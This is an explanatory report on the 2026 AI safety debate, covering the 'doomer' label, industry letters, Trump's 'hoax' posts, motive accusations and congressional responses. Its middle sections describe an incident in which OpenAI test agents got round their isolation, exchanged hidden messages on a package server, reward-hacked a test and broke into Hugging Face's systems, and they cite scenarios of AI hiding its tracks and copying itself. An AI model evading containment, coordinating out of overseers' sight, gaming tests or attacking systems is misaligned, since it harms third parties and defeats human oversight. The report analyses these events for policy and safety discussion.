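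Critics also disagree about what "safe" means. The center objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, faulted the company for having worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary chatbot errors. Both could call Anthropic unsafe, but they would want it to spend its money differently.

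Some people who shared the criticism refused to sign. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly released models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the statement "too strong". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that many AI safety groups had agreed in private but feared losing funding or their relationship with the company. He didn't name them, so outsiders can't check how many there were.

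### Sharing a demand and hiding a disagreement

People can support the same demand for different reasons without misleading anyone. If a government banned superintelligence, an evangelical leader who thinks it immoral and a computer scientist who thinks it uncontrollable would both get what they asked for, and both could explain their reasons in public. Problems arise when people use the same words for different demands.

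A simple test of these alliances is to imagine that the signatories win. Most people who signed the superintelligence statement would get what they wanted, although Gordon-Levitt would still see the chatbots and advertising he complained about. In the lawsuit, a judge can order a freeze or refuse one. But nobody could act on the complaint about "self-serving regulation" without first deciding whether Anthropic had sought too little regulation or too much.

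Hendrycks was open about the signatories' divisions. Constantin quotes him as saying that they "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. They did agree about Anthropic's power, but someone who read only the statement would not learn that some signatories wanted stricter safety rules and others feared such rules.

### Whether to blend the messages

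Advocates disagree about whether to combine these fears. Those in favour say that campaigning on present harms brings in people who would not join a campaign about extinction, and that exact wording matters more in a bill than in a public campaign. For example, if a developer had to meet a long list of conditions before releasing a model, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does, musicians could add copyright to the list without weakening a test for loss of control. Tegmark presented the breadth of the pro-human coalition as an achievement in itself and, according to Dawn, told reporters that it was striking at a time of deep political polarisation.

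The fears are connected in the theory of "gradual disempowerment", which Jedlička (2026) discusses in *Why do we need social singularity?* According to this theory, AI might replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer served them and nobody could reverse the change. If that is right, mass unemployment is an early stage of an existential risk, and Sanders had good reason to cite job losses in arguing for a treaty. Jedlička objects that such scenarios underestimate how much people would resist, and the assembly is a small example of that resistance.

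Other advocates, especially those who fear extinction most, would rather argue about extinction directly. They worry that a campaign about lesser harms will produce laws that address only those harms. The safety group that Roll Call cited in June made a similar complaint about the draft Great American AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives these advocates some support. It reported in March that 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. If the poll is right, campaigners may not need to cite present harms to make the case against superintelligence popular. But its 1,004 respondents chose between opposing statements, so it shows what they prefer but not what would change their vote.

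Congress was also responding to public unease. NPR reported that, in the week of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. The bill would do nothing about superintelligence or about the chatbots that were the reason bereaved parents had come to the assembly.

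## The September 2026 warnings and the word doomer

On 8 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On the 12th the company's chief executive called for slower progress, and on the 14th, the day before the Pro-Human Assembly met, President Trump called the danger a hoax. The three men were talking about different dangers. The argument that followed was largely about "doomers", a word that by then could mean anyone from people who expect extinction to people who want the government to regulate AI.

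### From the attack on Hugging Face to the "hoax" posts

The September warnings drew heavily on an event in July. OpenAI had been testing several of its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of very hard problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both limits through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages. They left messages for one another on the server, went online to look for answers and, starting on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day.

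On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more signed later. The signatories thought AI might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Sam Altman was coming to a similar view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

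Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coverage of the resignation also included Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%.

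Dario Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, and Altman endorsed its main idea that weekend. Trump responded on Monday in a burst of posts on Truth Social.

| Date | Speaker | Danger | When | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control the results | No date | Tools for controlling the pace, in case people need them |
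| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | Agreements between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei | AI agents take over the internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Possible in 6 to 12 months | Slower progress, starting now |
| 14 September | Donald Trump | Calls an AI takeover and the destruction of humanity a hoax | – | No guardrail except a strong and smart president |

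### What Amodei wrote and what Trump denied

Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

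A disaster on that scale would be hundreds of times larger than the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but it would not necessarily kill anyone. Amodei does not mention robots or extinction in either of his two reasons. Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Someone could agree with both posts and still expect the botnet Amodei described.

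Coxon and Hubinger had both made the larger claim the week before, so Trump did not invent it. Amodei had not rejected it. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and Amodei had earlier given a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The marching robots were a caricature, but the rest of Trump's denial fairly described what Coxon feared. Trump was wrong to treat the denial as a reason to reject guardrails in general, including those meant for smaller disasters.

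Trump also accepted that AI companies could do harm. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he objected less to government control of AI than to fixed rules. A week later he was still answering the most extreme version of the warnings, insisting that robots would not attack people any time soon, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported.

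Amodei's forecast has a deadline, between March and September 2027, but it is about what agents could do, so if no botnet appears, he could say that nobody let a capable enough group of agents loose. The July attack is good evidence that agents will sometimes break out and cooperate, but it doesn't show how soon they could control the whole internet.

### One attack, several readings

Much of what OpenAI found looks like unreliability. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had solved the problem, so these attacks did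 not improve their scores. The remedy for this is to train models to stop and report that a task is broken or impossible, which OpenAI says it is doing.

Other facts point to a security failure, and OpenAI (2026) first presented the event that way, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its statement of 21 July. The company had left out the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It was also not running its monitoring system on these tests. According to a later reconstruction, that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One team had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related incident in early July did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to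 attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about products on sale than about what happens inside AI companies.

By August OpenAI was also describing the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control, because the agents had taken dangerous actions that no human had directed. The agents certainly acted against their operators' wishes, but it is less clear whether people could readily stop them. Staff wiped the message board in early July without understanding what it was, and the agents had rebuilt it by the 8th. Once staff understood, they stopped the tests and locked the main model away. OpenAI failed to notice for weeks, which is different from noticing and being unable to act. Some agents also refused to join in, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

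The press adopted this reading faster than OpenAI did. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, which had not used it in its statement the day before.

Nate Soares, whose institute warns of extinction, treats such an attack as an early step on a longer path. He describes future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves, become as skilled in biology as they are in hacking, and eventually fill the continents with automated factories. The July attack is evidence for the first part of that path, since the agents got round controls and pooled their work, but it is not evidence about whether the factories will follow.

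People also drew opposite lessons for policy. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI wrote in a letter that models "going rogue" put essential systems at risk (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the leading companies to slow down together. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought the attack on his company proved that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Spreading capable models more widely makes sense if the next attacker is a criminal with a similar tool. OpenAI also expects that danger. A coordinated slowdown would not remove models that attackers already have.

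### "Emerging risks"

"Pacing the Frontier" said that society may need time "to address emerging risks". Soares complained that the phrase was "doing double duty". He thought readers would take it to mean agents that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while many signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

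The ambiguity matters little for the letter's request, because tools for slowing AI development would be useful to both groups, but it makes the letter weak evidence of what the signatories fear. The text does not prove that more than 1,000 insiders expect extinction, or that they worry only about hacking. The signatories were also self-selected. By one count, 1,095 of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, about 4% of the three companies' employees in this field, and half of the 1,095 worked at Anthropic.

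The letter's demand was equally easy to misread. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described the demand as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". The Internet Governance Project nevertheless saw a revival of "2023-vintage fears". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, a supporter of the letter, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

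By September the terms had become closer in meaning. Amodei wanted to slow progress immediately, so the Axios headline on Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, was fair. But Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting" the training of models. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time about controlling stronger ones.

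### Who counts as a doomer

On 15 September the news agency AFP published a guide to the dispute, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026). AFP divided people into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large technology companies. It named five doomers: Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned about AI for two decades.

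| Person | What he believes | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but people could lose control of it or use it for cyber-attacks and bioterrorism | Slower progress without a halt, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and coordination between companies and between governments |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI poses a significant risk of extinction, and more than 10% within a decade is "not unreasonable" | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
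| Yoshua Bengio | AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or through goals that conflict with human values, and the timing is very uncertain | The same ban as Hinton, AI that cannot harm people, and legal duties on developers such as those in SB 1047 |
| Max Tegmark | Companies are racing to build machines that people may be unable to control | The same ban as Hinton, together with protection for children, jobs and democracy |
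| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity | An international halt, so that nobody builds it |

Amodei runs a company that builds the kind of system Yudkowsky wants nobody to build. Both think AI could be disastrous, but so do many people in AFP's cautious middle. AFP places Altman in that group, although he had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and had just backed Amodei's call for pacing.

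Amodei does not accept the label. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), defines doomerism as believing that doom is inevitable or, more broadly, thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way". He urges people to avoid it, and blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash. By that definition, Yudkowsky's critics might call him a doomer, but Hinton gives doom a 10% chance, which is far from inevitable. Coxon is also hard to classify. The Information called him a doomsayer in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, though he wrote that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination.

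NPR introduced its guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (NPR, 2026), by saying that the debate had many perspectives rather than two opposing sides. That description fits the evidence better than AFP's three groups, which leave out people who worry mainly about discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. Because Yann LeCun doubts the existential danger, AFP also grouped him with the investors who want to build AI faster, but his doubts are little evidence of how fast he thinks companies should build it.

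In these arguments, "doomer" has at least three meanings: someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, someone who thinks it is a serious possibility, or someone who wants new rules for AI companies. Speakers who switch between these meanings can offer an objection to Yudkowsky as an answer to a state legislator who wants companies to report accidents. Scott Wiener had made much the same complaint about the opponents of SB 1047.

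### Are the warnings a scheme?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing himself as both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening people into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors, though "regulatory capture" usually means that an industry controls the officials who regulate it.

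Sacks later broadened his accusation. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he has blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he describes as rich and says includes former members of the Biden administration. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to growing competition from open models. Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic.

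These accusations are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, the company is hardly seeking them for profit, and it would have to be either foolish or sincere to support them.

A different version is more common on the left. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, building on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on the myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. Saying that a machine might end the world also makes it sound impressive. Ball objects that journalists took Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they worked in the industry, and cites the linguist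 Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Ball has a point that knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on whether humanity could survive one. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are also more likely to join companies that are trying to build it, so agreement among those companies' employees is weaker evidence than it seems. But Ball thinks the companies now believe their own myth. That theory explains how the belief spread but leaves open whether it is true. Hinton also does not fit the theory well, since he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger.

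Some evidence supports the charge of self-interest. Amodei calls on governments to make other leading companies accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. He says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the companies with that advantage are the ones already ahead. In July more than 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter organised by the chipmaker Nvidia against restrictions on open models, and the Internet Governance Project noted that Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

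A chief executive who sincerely believed that racing was dangerous, and that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else, would also want rules that applied to rivals. The people making the charge have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many AI companies. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang agreed with Trump that there was excessive alarm, would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Rejecting the warnings because of motive would therefore also justify rejecting the reassurances.

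Motive can show which statements need outside support. The account of the attack on Hugging Face has that support, because the victim detected the intrusion, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a separate investigation. METR is also one of the evaluators that Amodei suggests placing inside companies, so it may benefit if that happens. Coxon's claim that senior people privately fear extinction rests largely on his word. Hubinger and another Anthropic employee publicly agreed with him, but they could speak with certainty only for themselves. Amodei's forecast about the internet rests on his own judgement. None of this shows how likely extinction is.

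### A study of 10,000 posts

Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out whether the backlash was organised in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston is a participant in the dispute, because he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies.

He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that promoted the case against AI safety campaigners. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, and their use spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

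Johnston found that much of this activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political organisations. The group included Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and the super PAC network Leading the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few on the left who consider fears about AI to be industry hype.

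The study is useful evidence of who was speaking loudly, but weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety and for the accounts that made them, so his collection can't show what proportion of all criticism came from people with industry connections. One would also expect a sudden rise after a post that well over 100 million people saw, even if everyone were acting independently. Stronger evidence of coordination would be shared instructions, payments, or identical wording that appeared before the news did. It would also help to compare the attacks with safety campaigners' posts from the same weeks, which might show the same spike and overlapping connections.

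His categories also range from insults, such as calling someone a cultist, to policy positions that people can hold honestly, such as the claim that liability law is enough. Counting them together makes the backlash look more uniform than it was, much as the word "doomer" makes its targets look more alike than they are.

Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to draw public attention to AI's dangers, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Some of the money on that side has come from Elon Musk and Anthropic. Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a funded campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. That is reasonable, but it does not refute the accusation against the safety groups. Both sides pay to spread their arguments, and readers have to judge those arguments separately from the funding.

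### What Washington did

Trump's first policy response to the warnings was to rely on existing laws. In a post on 19 September he referred to an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar", promised not to hinder the industry's growth, and wrote that the government would look for "BAD" using the existing criminal and civil justice system. The post did not propose a duty to test models or slow their development. The voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 dates from June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

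The most extreme warnings gave Trump an easy target, but his record suggests that he would probably have rejected new rules even if Coxon had never posted and nobody had confused robots with botnets. He had opposed state AI laws since 2025 and had long argued that limits on American companies would help China. Basu thinks he also saw the AI boom as his own achievement.

By early December 2026, the warnings had led to proposals in Congress but no law. Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns within a day and promised his bill for a pause, which would address fears of extinction or permanent loss of control. Ted Cruz and two other senators were drafting a narrower bill that, at least as Cruz described it, would address fears of weapons. The early November election and the unsettled question of state laws slowed both bills, and disagreement about the danger may have slowed them too.

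Some critics thought Congress was right to wait. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that there is no single "AI" to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and that existing law could deal with them if legislators modified it where necessary. He claimed support from both Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan had written that talk of new legal regimes should not "distract" from existing laws, but in the same post she said that the country "can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing them. Lind therefore made her sound closer to Trump than she was.

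Existing law covers some of these dangers well. Breaking into a bank is a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because hacking laws generally require a person who intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. Khan's post was about companies that create and release dangerous or defective products, but the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
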